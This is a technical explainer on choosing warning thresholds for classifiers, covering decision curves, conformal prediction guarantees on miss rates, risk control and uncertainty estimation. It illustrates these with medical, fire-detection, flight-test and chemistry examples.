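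*Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling, 2006) found that thresholds found by search had lower costs than the theoretical threshold on 9 of 12 data sets. Sheng and Ling applied the formula to decision tree scores without recalibrating them, so the result shows only that the formula needs calibrated scores. Searching also has drawbacks, because the result can depend on a handful of cases if danger is rare, and the developer has to repeat the search whenever the costs change. Instead of using costs, some developers choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target.

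### Net benefit and decision curves

People who disagree about costs will choose different thresholds, and one system may be better at 5% while another is better at 20%. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for comparing systems over a whole range of thresholds in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It uses a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

TP is the number of correct warnings, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of all cases and pₜ the threshold. The last factor, pₜ/(1 − pₜ), is the odds at the threshold, which equal the extra harm from a false alarm divided by the extra harm from a miss. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of one correct warning.

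Vickers and colleagues use an invented example about men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. Of these men, 10% have an aggressive cancer. Doctors could biopsy all the men or only those who test positive on a second test, which has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 men, the second test correctly flags 40 and falsely flags 90. The table gives the resulting net benefit per 1,000 men. Doing no biopsies always has a net benefit of 0.

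| Threshold | Cost of a missed cancer, in unnecessary biopsies | Biopsy after a positive second test | Biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 35.3 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 9 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 17.5 | −125.0 |

A net benefit of 30 is worth as much as finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 5%, the best policy is to biopsy everyone, because the second test misses 60 of the 100 cancers. Above about 7%, the second test is better.

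A decision curve plots these values, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and one line for each system or policy. The best choice is the one whose line is highest at every threshold a reasonable person might choose. For this biopsy, Vickers and colleagues consider thresholds above 20% unreasonable. Low thresholds suit a man with young children who fears a missed cancer, and higher ones suit an older man who dislikes invasive procedures.

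*Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* reports the net benefit of a model that predicts an inflammatory reaction to the repair of a weakened artery. At a threshold of 20%, the model had a net benefit of 6.7 per 100 patients in one validation set and 5.9 in a later one, compared with −4.0 for treating everyone. The figure for treating everyone implies that about 17% of patients had the reaction, so a perfect model would have had a net benefit of about 17 per 100.

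Recalibration can raise net benefit without improving discrimination. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* describes a model that predicts a chemical change in the DNA of brain tumours. Platt scaling raised the model's net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264 at a threshold of 0.575 by moving some patients across the threshold. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for heart surgery, found that decision curves, which plot net benefit across thresholds, are still uncommon in that field. It concludes that most of the published machine learning models have no evidence that they would improve decisions.

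### Tiered warnings

A system can have more than one level of warning if people can respond in more than one way. In a hypothetical hospital, for example, an amber alert sends a nurse to check the patient and a red alert calls the emergency team.

| | Stable patient | Deteriorating patient |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0 | 100 |
| Amber alert | 1 | 40 |
| Red alert | 10 | 10 |

Each threshold comes from applying Elkan's formula to two neighbouring rows. Amber becomes better than silence at 1 / (1 + 60), or 1.6%, and red becomes better than amber at 9 / (9 + 30), or 23%. An extra tier is only worth having if the response to it does some good. If the nurse's check hardly helped, so that an amber alert for a deteriorating patient cost 95 instead of 40, amber would never have the lowest expected cost. The hospital should then drop it and use a single threshold of 10%, where red becomes better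 than silence.

Hospitals don't always calculate alert thresholds from the consequences of false alarms and missed cases. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) built amber and red alerts for a hospital in Wigan, England. Their model produces a risk score that isn't a probability, so they couldn't calculate thresholds that way. They chose scores of 50 and 80 after looking at how many alerts were right and how many deteriorations each threshold caught.

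Weather services use tiers too, and how they grade forecasters can undermine the thresholds. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) point out that under many common performance measures, the warning probability that earns the best score varies from one forecast to the next. Under some, it depends on how often the event occurred in the sample rather than on the risk that suits the public. Forecasters who want a good grade may then warn at the wrong probability. Taggart and colleagues, of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, propose scores that reward warning at a fixed probability. A variant reduces the penalty for near misses and close false alarms.

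### Disputed costs

Anyone who sets a threshold is assuming how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, even if they never state it and can't measure either harm. A doctor who uses a cut-off of 0.5 is treating a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A common objection is that nobody knows how the harms compare, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, states that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

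To use the formula, one needs to estimate only how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, which is easier than estimating how bad each one is. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one aggressive cancer. If the answer is ten, the threshold is 10%. A rough ratio is often enough. If one person thinks eating a death cap is 100 times as bad as wasting an edible mushroom and another thinks it is 10,000 times as bad, their thresholds are about 1% and 0.01%. Both would discard a mushroom with a 4% chance of being a death cap, and they would disagree only when the chance is between about 0.01% and 1%.

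Costs can also differ from case to case. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* uses card payments as an example. The company earns 2% of each legitimate payment it accepts, loses €10 by refusing one, and loses the full amount plus €20 by accepting a fraudulent one. It should therefore refuse a payment close to zero when the probability of fraud is above 33%, but the threshold falls to 9% for €100 and about 2% for very large sums. Even a single threshold of 3%, found by search, raised the profit on the test payments to €238,123, from €235,235 with the default threshold of 50%. Accepting every payment would have earned €216,525.

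The same approach works for people. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, and one calibrated probability can serve them all. Choosing a threshold is harder when one person sets it and another bears the harm. A hospital that pays for unnecessary scans but doesn't suffer from missed cancers has a reason to set its threshold too high. The formula doesn't specify whose losses should count.

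### Catastrophic costs

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* also uses a death cap as an example in its introduction, but assigns an infinite loss to eating it. If there is a 20% chance that a mushroom is a death cap, the expected loss is infinite for eating it and 0.8 for discarding it. Discarding it is the right choice, but an infinite loss would also mean discarding a mushroom with a one-in-a-trillion risk. The warning threshold would be zero, and since no classifier can rule out danger completely, the system would always warn.

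Few people behave as if death were an infinite loss. People drive to restaurants, for instance, accepting a small risk of death to get a good meal. A very large but finite loss fits this behaviour better and allows a classifier to pass some mushrooms without a warning.

Always warning can be the right policy even if the harm from a missed case is treated as finite. If 4% of the mushrooms that people photograph are deadly, the features in a photograph must be about 42 times as common among edible mushrooms as among deadly ones to bring the risk below a warning threshold of 0.1%. An app that can't find such evidence can only usefully advise "don't eat it", so it adds nothing to a printed notice with the same advice. Developers should therefore compare their system with always warning, as decision curves do, as well as with never warning.

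### Limited capacity

The formula treats each case separately, but hospital staff can answer only so many alerts. Joshi and colleagues rejected a threshold of about 20, which would have matched the emergency level of NEWS2, the standard British warning score, because it would have produced more alerts and a smaller share would have been correct. In a live test on 2,625 patients, 45% of amber alerts were correct and they caught 20% of deteriorations, compared with 16% and 38% for NEWS2.

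For every 100 deteriorations, NEWS2 catches 18 more than the amber alerts do but raises about 175 more false alarms, or roughly ten for each extra deterioration it catches. A hospital that replaced NEWS2 with the amber alerts would be treating ten false alarms as worse than one missed deterioration. Joshi and colleagues avoid that choice by recommending that hospitals use both.

When capacity is short, decisions can still take into account how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose that comparison gives a threshold of 5% and 60 patients exceed it, but the emergency team can visit only 20. If a visit helps every patient equally, the team should see the 20 with the highest risk. If the last of them has a risk of 18%, the shortage has raised the threshold to 18%, and the hospital is acting as if a miss were only 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 19 times. The other 40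 patients would be worth a visit if there were more staff. Raising the threshold without recording the original one would hide that shortage.

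## Can a system guarantee a limit on missed dangers?

A warning threshold based on how bad each kind of error is works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and small probabilities are hard to estimate. Developers can instead decide what share of dangerous cases they are prepared to miss, such as 5%, and look for a threshold that stays within this limit. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, provides such thresholds and a proof that they meet the limit. The proof applies to any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, but it guarantees the limit only on average over many cases and assumes that future cases resemble past ones.

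### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction usually produces a prediction set, a list of categories that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction.

The developer first runs a trained classifier on n held-out cases with known categories. Each case gets a strangeness score (the technical term is nonconformity score), which is high if the true category fits the classifier's output badly. The simplest choice is 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the true category. The developer then sorts the n strangeness scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position

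⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where α is the acceptable share of errors and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the cut-off q. For a new case, the prediction set lists every category whose strangeness would be at most q, which means every category with a classifier score of at least 1 − q.

With 19 held-out mushrooms and an α of 10%, the position is 0.9 × 20, or 18. If the 18th strangeness score is 0.93, the set contains every category that scores at least 0.07. A photograph that scores 0.844 for "edible", 0.114 for "harmless but inedible" and 0.042 for "poisonous" therefore gets a set containing only the first two categories.

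The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the true category) ≥ 1 − α

If all 20 mushrooms are ranked by strangeness, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being no stranger than the 18th held-out mushroom, in which case the new mushroom's set contains the true category. This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 20 cases is equally likely. Random draws from one population are exchangeable, but photographs from a new phone or another country may not be exchangeable with the held-out ones.

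The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the sets get larger. Random scores would still give 90% coverage, with sets too large to be useful.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients, but people often misread it as a statement about the case in front of them. Hullman and colleagues cite medical papers that describe prediction sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every patient without further assumptions about the data. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) gives the example of a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of cases and hard in the other 10%. Prediction sets would have 90% coverage if they included the correct diagnosis in every easy case but missed it in every hard one, where a doctor needs help.

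### A threshold for warnings

A warning system can use the same idea on dangerous cases alone. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, sorts the scores of n known dangerous cases from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where α is now the highest acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding down. A new dangerous case is equally likely to fall anywhere among the n known ones, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most k / (n + 1), which is no more than α.

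With 199 dangerous cases and a target of 5%, k is 10, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. With 99 cases and a target of 1%, k is 1, and the threshold is the lowest score among the known dangerous cases. With 98 cases and the same target, 0.01 × 99 is less than 1, so k is 0. No score is low enough to support the guarantee, so the system has to warn about every case.

When a danger is rare and examples are few, a system can't guarantee a very low miss rate. A hospital with 5,000 held-out patients, 50 of them septic, can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%, unless it warns about every patient. The other 4,950 patients don't help, because they don't show how low a septic patient's risk score can be.

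The warnings depend only on the order of the scores. Platt scaling with a positive slope would change the threshold and the scores together, so the same patients would get warnings. The guarantee still holds if the base rate changes, as long as the dangerous cases look the same as before. The method puts no limit on false alarms, whose number depends on how well the classifier separates dangerous cases from harmless ones.

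### Fire and smoke detectors

Sandireddy tested the procedure on two freely available programs, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, which are small enough to run on cheap cameras. Each draws boxes around suspected fire or smoke and attaches a confidence to each box. In the simplest version of the test, an image's score was the highest confidence of any box in it. The 4,306 images showed fire, smoke, both or neither. Sandireddy randomly split them into halves 200 times, each time using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

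| Threshold | YOLOv8n, missed | YOLOv8n, false alarms | YOLOv5s, missed | YOLOv5s, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| For a 10% target | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| For a 5% target | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| For a 1% target | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

The two detectors ranked images almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.993 and 0.995, but at a threshold of 0.5 one missed twice as many fires as the other. The threshold for missing 5% of fires was typically 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s. A user who copied a threshold from one detector to the other could not have noticed the error without labelled images.

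False alarms rose steeply at the 1% target because the detectors can barely detect some fires. In a few images, such as one of a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset, they drew no box even at a confidence of 0.001. These images score zero, so no threshold above zero can catch them. Sandireddy also tried ignoring boxes that covered less than 0.1% of the picture, on the theory that they were mostly noise. At the 1% target, this raised the false alarm rate to 19.1% for one detector and 21.9% for the other, because the small boxes had been the only evidence of distant fires.

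A camera that takes one picture a minute would raise about 33 false alarms a day at a false alarm rate of 2.3%, and about 132 at 9.2%. The rate may be lower in real use, because many of the harmless test images show fog, clouds or lamps that resemble smoke or fire.

The average miss rate also hides differences between types of image. At the 5% target, YOLOv8n caught 99.6% of the images with both fire and smoke and 95.4% of those with fire alone, but only 91.8% of those with smoke alone. YOLOv5s caught 91.4% of the smoke-only images. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the detectors were weakest on the images that matter most for early warning. Setting the threshold from smoke-only images would correct this but cause more false alarms.

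The detectors predictably met their targets on average, because randomly splitting one image collection makes the halves exchangeable, so the theorem applies to them. The study is better evidence of the harm done by fixed thresholds than of how a calibrated threshold would perform on a new hillside.

### Average guarantees and high-probability guarantees

The limit on misses applies to the average miss rate over all the sets of held-out cases that a developer might have collected. A hospital has only one such set, so its true miss rate may be above the limit. If the set has 99 dangerous cases and the hospital uses the lowest of their scores as its threshold, the miss rate is 1% on average, but there is a 37% chance that the hospital's true miss rate is above 1% and a 14% chance that it is above 2%.

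Neyman–Pearson classification offers a stronger promise. Its name comes from two statisticians whose theory of testing puts a cap on one kind of error and then minimises the other. Sandireddy cites an algorithm by Tong, Feng and Li that also takes its threshold from the sorted scores of one class but chooses a lower position, so that the true miss rate stays below the target with high probability. If no two scores are equal, the chance that a threshold at position k breaks the limit is

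P(true miss rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The developer takes the largest k that keeps this chance below, say, 5%. For k = 1 the formula reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, which determines the smallest number of dangerous cases needed for each target.

| Target miss rate | Cases needed to meet it on average | Cases needed to meet it with 95% probability |
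|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The difference between the two guarantees shrinks with more data. For 1,000 dangerous cases and a 5% target, the threshold is the 50th-lowest score under the average guarantee and the 39th-lowest under the stronger one. A manufacturer that calibrates thousands of devices separately may care mainly about the average, but a hospital that sets one threshold and keeps it for years has more reason to want the stronger guarantee.

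### An alarm for test pilots

All these guarantees hold only to the extent that the held-out cases resemble future ones, and for some dangers the held-out cases have to come from a simulator. In a flight test, pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in an aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm that signals the pilot to break off before the aircraft becomes unsafe, defined as a sideways acceleration of half the strength of gravity.

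The researchers simulated aircraft with randomly varied properties until 50 runs had become unsafe. A simple model uses the latest readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. The alarm then measures whether this prediction is closer to the unsafe examples or the safe ones, and conformal calibration determines how close to the unsafe examples the prediction must be to trigger an alert.

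The researchers repeated the procedure with ten sets of simulated runs and tested it on 500 further flights. The share of unsafe flights without a timely alert stayed below the chosen limit. The alarm also gave alerts on fewer safe flights than most alternatives, including one that watched only the current acceleration. The exception was an alarm that compared the predicted acceleration directly with the safety limit, which suggests that the prediction mattered more than the learned comparison. Feldman and colleagues intend their method for cases where nobody can write the safety limit as a single number.

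With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest target miss rate that avoids constant alerts is again about 2%. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft is another random draw from the simulator's range. If the aircraft's properties lie outside that range, the limit on misses no longer holds. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, so even an alert that comes on time might leave the pilot too little time to act.

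Some methods partly correct for changing conditions. Hullman and colleagues mention methods that give more weight to the held-out cases that most resemble the new ones, and others that adjust the threshold after each error. Weighting requires some knowledge of how conditions have changed, while adjusting the threshold only works if someone finds out soon afterwards which cases were dangerous.

### How an average can leave out the rare class

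Ordinary prediction sets use one cut-off for all categories, which can leave a rare category almost unprotected. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) measured this in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, using four collections of chemical compounds. In each, a classifier chose between two labels, and the prediction sets had a coverage target of 90%. The table shows how often the sets for compounds in the rarer class contained the right label, with one cut-off for both classes and with a separate cut-off for each.

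| Rarer class | Share of compounds | Coverage, one cut-off | Coverage, separate cut-offs | Mean set size, one cut-off | Mean set size, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the enzyme BACE1 | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Doesn't cross the blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Triggers a stress response in cells | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Failed clinical trials for toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 | 1.75 |

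In the blood–brain barrier data, overall coverage was 90.2%, just as promised, because coverage of the common class was 98.1%. Overall coverage is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each class. If it is exactly on target, then

shortfall of the rare class = (share of common class / share of rare class) × surplus of the common class

The common class had a surplus of 8.1 percentage points and was 3.26 times as large as the rare one. The formula gives a shortfall of 26.4 points and a coverage of 63.6%, close to the measured 64.8%. It can't predict the shortfall in advance, because the surplus has to be measured first, but it does show how low coverage can fall. With a 90% target, the surplus can be as large as 10 points, so a class that makes up less than 10% of all cases can lose its coverage entirely without breaking the guarantee, as nearly happened to the toxic compounds.

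The problem arises because common compounds are easier to classify. They supply most of the strangeness scores, and their low scores pull the single cut-off down to a level that many rare compounds exceed. The same problem appeared with a neural network that reads molecular structure (63.3% coverage in the blood–brain barrier data) and with a pretrained chemical language model (72.4%). Improving calibration with temperature scaling wouldn't fix it, because with two categories this method preserves the order of the strangeness scores and so leaves every prediction set unchanged.

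Class-conditional, or Mondrian, conformal prediction fixes this by calculating a cut-off for each class from that class's own held-out cases, so the guarantee holds within each class. However, it produces longer sets. For the toxicity data, the mean size rose to 1.75, so at least three quarters of the compounds got a set with both labels, "toxic or not toxic". The classifier couldn't tell whether most of the compounds were toxic, and the shorter sets had made this hard to see. Each run had only about 28 toxic compounds for calibration. With so few, rounding alone raises the expected coverage to 27/29, or 93%, which accounts for most of the overshoot.

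The effect is textbook theory, as Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov acknowledge, and it isn't limited to chemistry or small data sets. In large collections of photographs, including ImageNet, Kaur and colleagues found that the more confident a classifier was in a wrong first answer, the less likely the set was to contain the right one. Their alternative varies the cut-off with the classifier's confidence and a trust score, which compares a case's distance from training cases in the predicted category with its distance from those in other categories. This generally made coverage more even, including across skin types in photographs of skin conditions, but it doesn't guarantee anything for an individual patient.

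### Limits on other kinds of loss

Some errors are matters of degree. A program that outlines tumours on scans may find most of a tumour and miss its edge. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits the average of any bounded loss, such as the share of tumour pixels that the program misses. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, summarise the procedure. The developer starts from a range of settings ordered by caution and chooses the least cautious one that satisfies

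(n × mean loss on held-out cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. The formula adds one imaginary case with the worst possible result. With 99 held-out scans, a largest loss of 1 and a target of 10%, the mean share of missed pixels on those scans may be at most 9.1%. If the loss is simply 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure is the same as conformal prediction.

An average loss of 10% could mean that the program misses a tenth of every tumour, or that it finds nine out of ten tumours completely and misses the other. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, therefore extend the method to limit the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. They also warn that imposing a limit on misses after training can cause many false positives, which they reduce by including the limit in the training.

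Marcondes e Resende and colleagues address the unequal protection that a single threshold gives easy and hard cases. When they set a 10% target for missed pixels in images of bowel polyps, a single threshold led to losses well below the target on easy images and far above it on hard ones. Their method estimates how the expected loss on each image depends on the threshold, then sets each image's threshold so that the estimated loss is the same for all images. Errors in these estimates can't break the overall guarantee, but they can leave hard images less protected. In all eight of the researchers' tests, the method had the lowest average loss in the worst-served group.

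Conformal risk control also requires the loss to be monotone, meaning that it never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Missed pixels meet this condition because marking more of the scan can't increase them. But the error rate among the cases a classifier answers can rise when the developer requires more confidence to answer, because the classifier may withhold right answers as well as wrong ones.

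When losses are not monotone, some settings may look safe on the held-out cases by luck, and the procedure can pick one of them. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that the average loss can then exceed the target by at most an amount roughly proportional to √(log m / n), where m is the number of settings tried and n is the number of held-out cases. With 100 settings, 1,000 cases and a largest loss of 1, the excess can be up to 5.6 percentage points. Trying 200 settings raises this maximum only to 6.1 points, while using 10,000 cases with the original 100 settings lowers it to 1.8. A developer with 1,000 cases and 100 settings who needs a limit of 10% can therefore aim for 4.4%, provided that the most cautious setting meets that lower figure.

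*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases its guarantee on stability instead. If leaving out any one held-out case hardly changes the loss at the chosen setting, the choice depended little on luck, and the true loss can exceed the target only slightly. For a classifier that answers only above a confidence threshold, the limit on this excess depends on how many places the threshold moves in the sorted list of cases when one case is left out. If it moves by three places on average, with 999 held-out cases and a 10% target for wrong answers, the excess is at most 0.54 percentage points. Angelopoulos expects such small movements when confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones reasonably well.

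### Do guaranteed rates help people decide?

Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage is often not what a decision-maker needs. A doctor who knows that a skin growth has a 6% chance of being melanoma can compare this number with the risk at which a biopsy is worthwhile. If she instead gets a set containing "harmless mole" and "melanoma", she can't tell whether the chance of melanoma is 6% or 60%. They also find that someone who wants the best result on average has no single correct way to act on a set.

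A coverage of 95% is an average over all the sets a system produces, so a particular set may be more or less likely than that to contain the true condition. In one example, three conditions have base rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set with 95% coverage contains the two less common ones. A reader might naturally divide the 95% between those two in proportion to their base rates, which gives 63% and 32%, and leave 5% for the most common condition. This is a mistake, because sets with these two members might contain the true condition only 70% of the time, while other sets almost always do.

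Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show that prediction sets are the right tool for someone who wants to maximise the benefit assured with a probability of, say, 95%, rather than the average benefit. Financial analysts call this assured benefit value at risk. If such a person knows only the prediction set, the best rule is to compare each action's worst outcome over the categories in the set and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a well-designed set keeps all the information this person needs, because even with full knowledge of the probabilities, the best policy is equivalent to applying this rule to some prediction set. These sets take the value of each action into account, so they differ from the standard ones.

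They tested the idea on chest X-rays from healthy people and patients with COVID-19, pneumonia or another lung abnormality. Part of their table of benefits shows how the two approaches differ.

| | No action | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 8 |

If the set contains both conditions, the worst outcome is 0 for doing nothing and 4 for testing, so the cautious rule selects testing. The policy that maximised the average benefit took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. The cautious method, with a 2% error rate, reduced that share to under 10% and lowered the average benefit by less than 5%.

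Much of that contrast comes from the table of benefits. Testing a healthy person loses 6 points and missing COVID-19 loses 8. If every patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, testing has the higher average benefit only when the chance of COVID-19 exceeds 6/14, or 43%. A larger penalty for a missed infection would lower that threshold. The experiment shows that caution can compensate for penalties that understate the harm, which is useful when people can't agree on the penalties. It doesn't show that probabilities are the wrong basis for a decision.

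The cautious rule can even be reckless, because it ignores everything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, calculate the highest average loss that an action can have if the set contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α:

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

The second term counts only if the worst loss outside the set is larger than the worst loss inside it. Suppose the set contains only "edible", α is 5%, and the losses are still 1,000 for eating a death cap and 1 for discarding an edible mushroom. The cautious rule recommends eating because the worst loss inside the set is 0. By the formula, eating has a loss of up to 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and discarding has a loss of 1. Eating becomes the better choice only if α is below 0.1%, and a nontrivial set with that guarantee requires at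 least 999 held-out mushrooms.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment after multiplying most of the losses for wrong treatment by ten. As α grew, the cautious method's losses rose sharply, while their method's losses stayed nearly as low as those from acting on calibrated probabilities. Their derivation assumes that coverage holds for each individual case, which no method can guarantee in general, so the support for using their method with ordinary sets comes from the experiments.

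Setting a limit on the miss rate still requires weighing the harm of missed dangers against the harm of false alarms. When Sandireddy lowered the target miss rate for YOLOv8n from 5% to 1%, the detector caught 3.9 more of every 100 fires and raised false alarms on 6.9 more of every 100 harmless images. If one image in 1,000 shows fire or smoke, the stricter target adds about 1,800 false alarms for each extra fire caught. Choosing it then means treating a missed fire as at least 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm.

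## When should a classifier decline to decide?

A classifier abstains when it declines to decide and passes the case to a person or a further test. A prediction set that lists both "harmless mole" and "melanoma" is a mild form of abstention, because it leaves the choice to the doctor. The two main reasons to abstain are that the case is too ambiguous for even a perfect model to classify with certainty, or that it is unlike anything in the training data.

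### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a program that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. A score of 50% may mean that the scan is ambiguous and that half the patients with such a scan need a cast. It may also mean that the scan clearly shows the answer, but the program hasn't learned to read it. Uncertainty from ambiguity is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic.

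Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different responses. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compare a clear photograph of an unfamiliar object with one in which something hides the object. A person may recognise the unfamiliar object, but nobody can identify the hidden one without a new picture. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something else can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often describe as irreducible. For instance, a blood test may settle a case that pulse and temperature leave open.

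A single score can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, even if it is calibrated. Half of the patients with a calibrated score of 50% need a cast, whether their scans are ambiguous or are clear but the program can't interpret them. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two independent labels for each scan would reveal the difference, because two doctors would disagree on half of the fully ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. This method works for doctors' opinions but not for outcomes such as sepsis, because each patient either develops it or doesn't, and a second independent outcome can't be observed.

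### Ensembles and dropout

A common way to estimate unfamiliarity is to train several networks on the same data, each from different random starting values, and see how much their answers differ. This is a deep ensemble. Its disagreement is usually measured with entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which is 0 for a certain answer and highest when all categories have the same score:

disagreement = entropy of the averaged scores − average entropy of each network's scores

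Two invented scans show how this works with five networks.

| Scores for "needs a cast" | Average score | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.399 | 0.294 |

On the usual interpretation, the average entropy measures ambiguity and the disagreement measures unfamiliarity, so the top scan is purely ambiguous and the other is partly unfamiliar.

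An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training, memory and computing as one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing so afterward. The program runs each case through the network many times (50 times in the tests by de Jong and colleagues) and measures how much the answers vary.

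*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on small photographs in ten categories, badly damaged versions of those photographs, and pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the categories.

| | Single network | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar photographs | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| ECE, familiar photographs | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
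| Accuracy, damaged photographs | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| ECE, damaged photographs | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| AUC for telling house numbers from familiar photographs | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 |

The ensemble had the best-calibrated scores, but on damaged photographs its confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Dropout improved calibration but did not make house numbers easier to detect. The original study of deep ensembles, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), had already found that dropout gave high confidence to some examples from unknown categories.

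Zamyatin and colleagues also tested BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their internal numbers and together need little more computing resources than one network. Its members were nearly identical, and their disagreement on images of house numbers was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble therefore saved resources but lost most of the signal that an ensemble is meant to provide. The method's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

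### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Several recent studies cast doubt on whether disagreement and average entropy measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the two estimates are highly correlated. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) puts the rank correlations in that benchmark between 0.8 and 0.999. At the upper end, the two estimates would rank cases in almost the same order.

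De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation alone doesn't prove failure, because difficult images may be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. They therefore changed one source of uncertainty at a time. Adding training data should reduce only unfamiliarity, and randomly swapping labels should increase only ambiguity. Disagreement within deep ensembles closely followed the amount of training data, with a correlation above 0.95 on one image collection. The ambiguity estimates failed because they rose as the training set grew. An ensemble trained on ImageNet gave the same mixed result.

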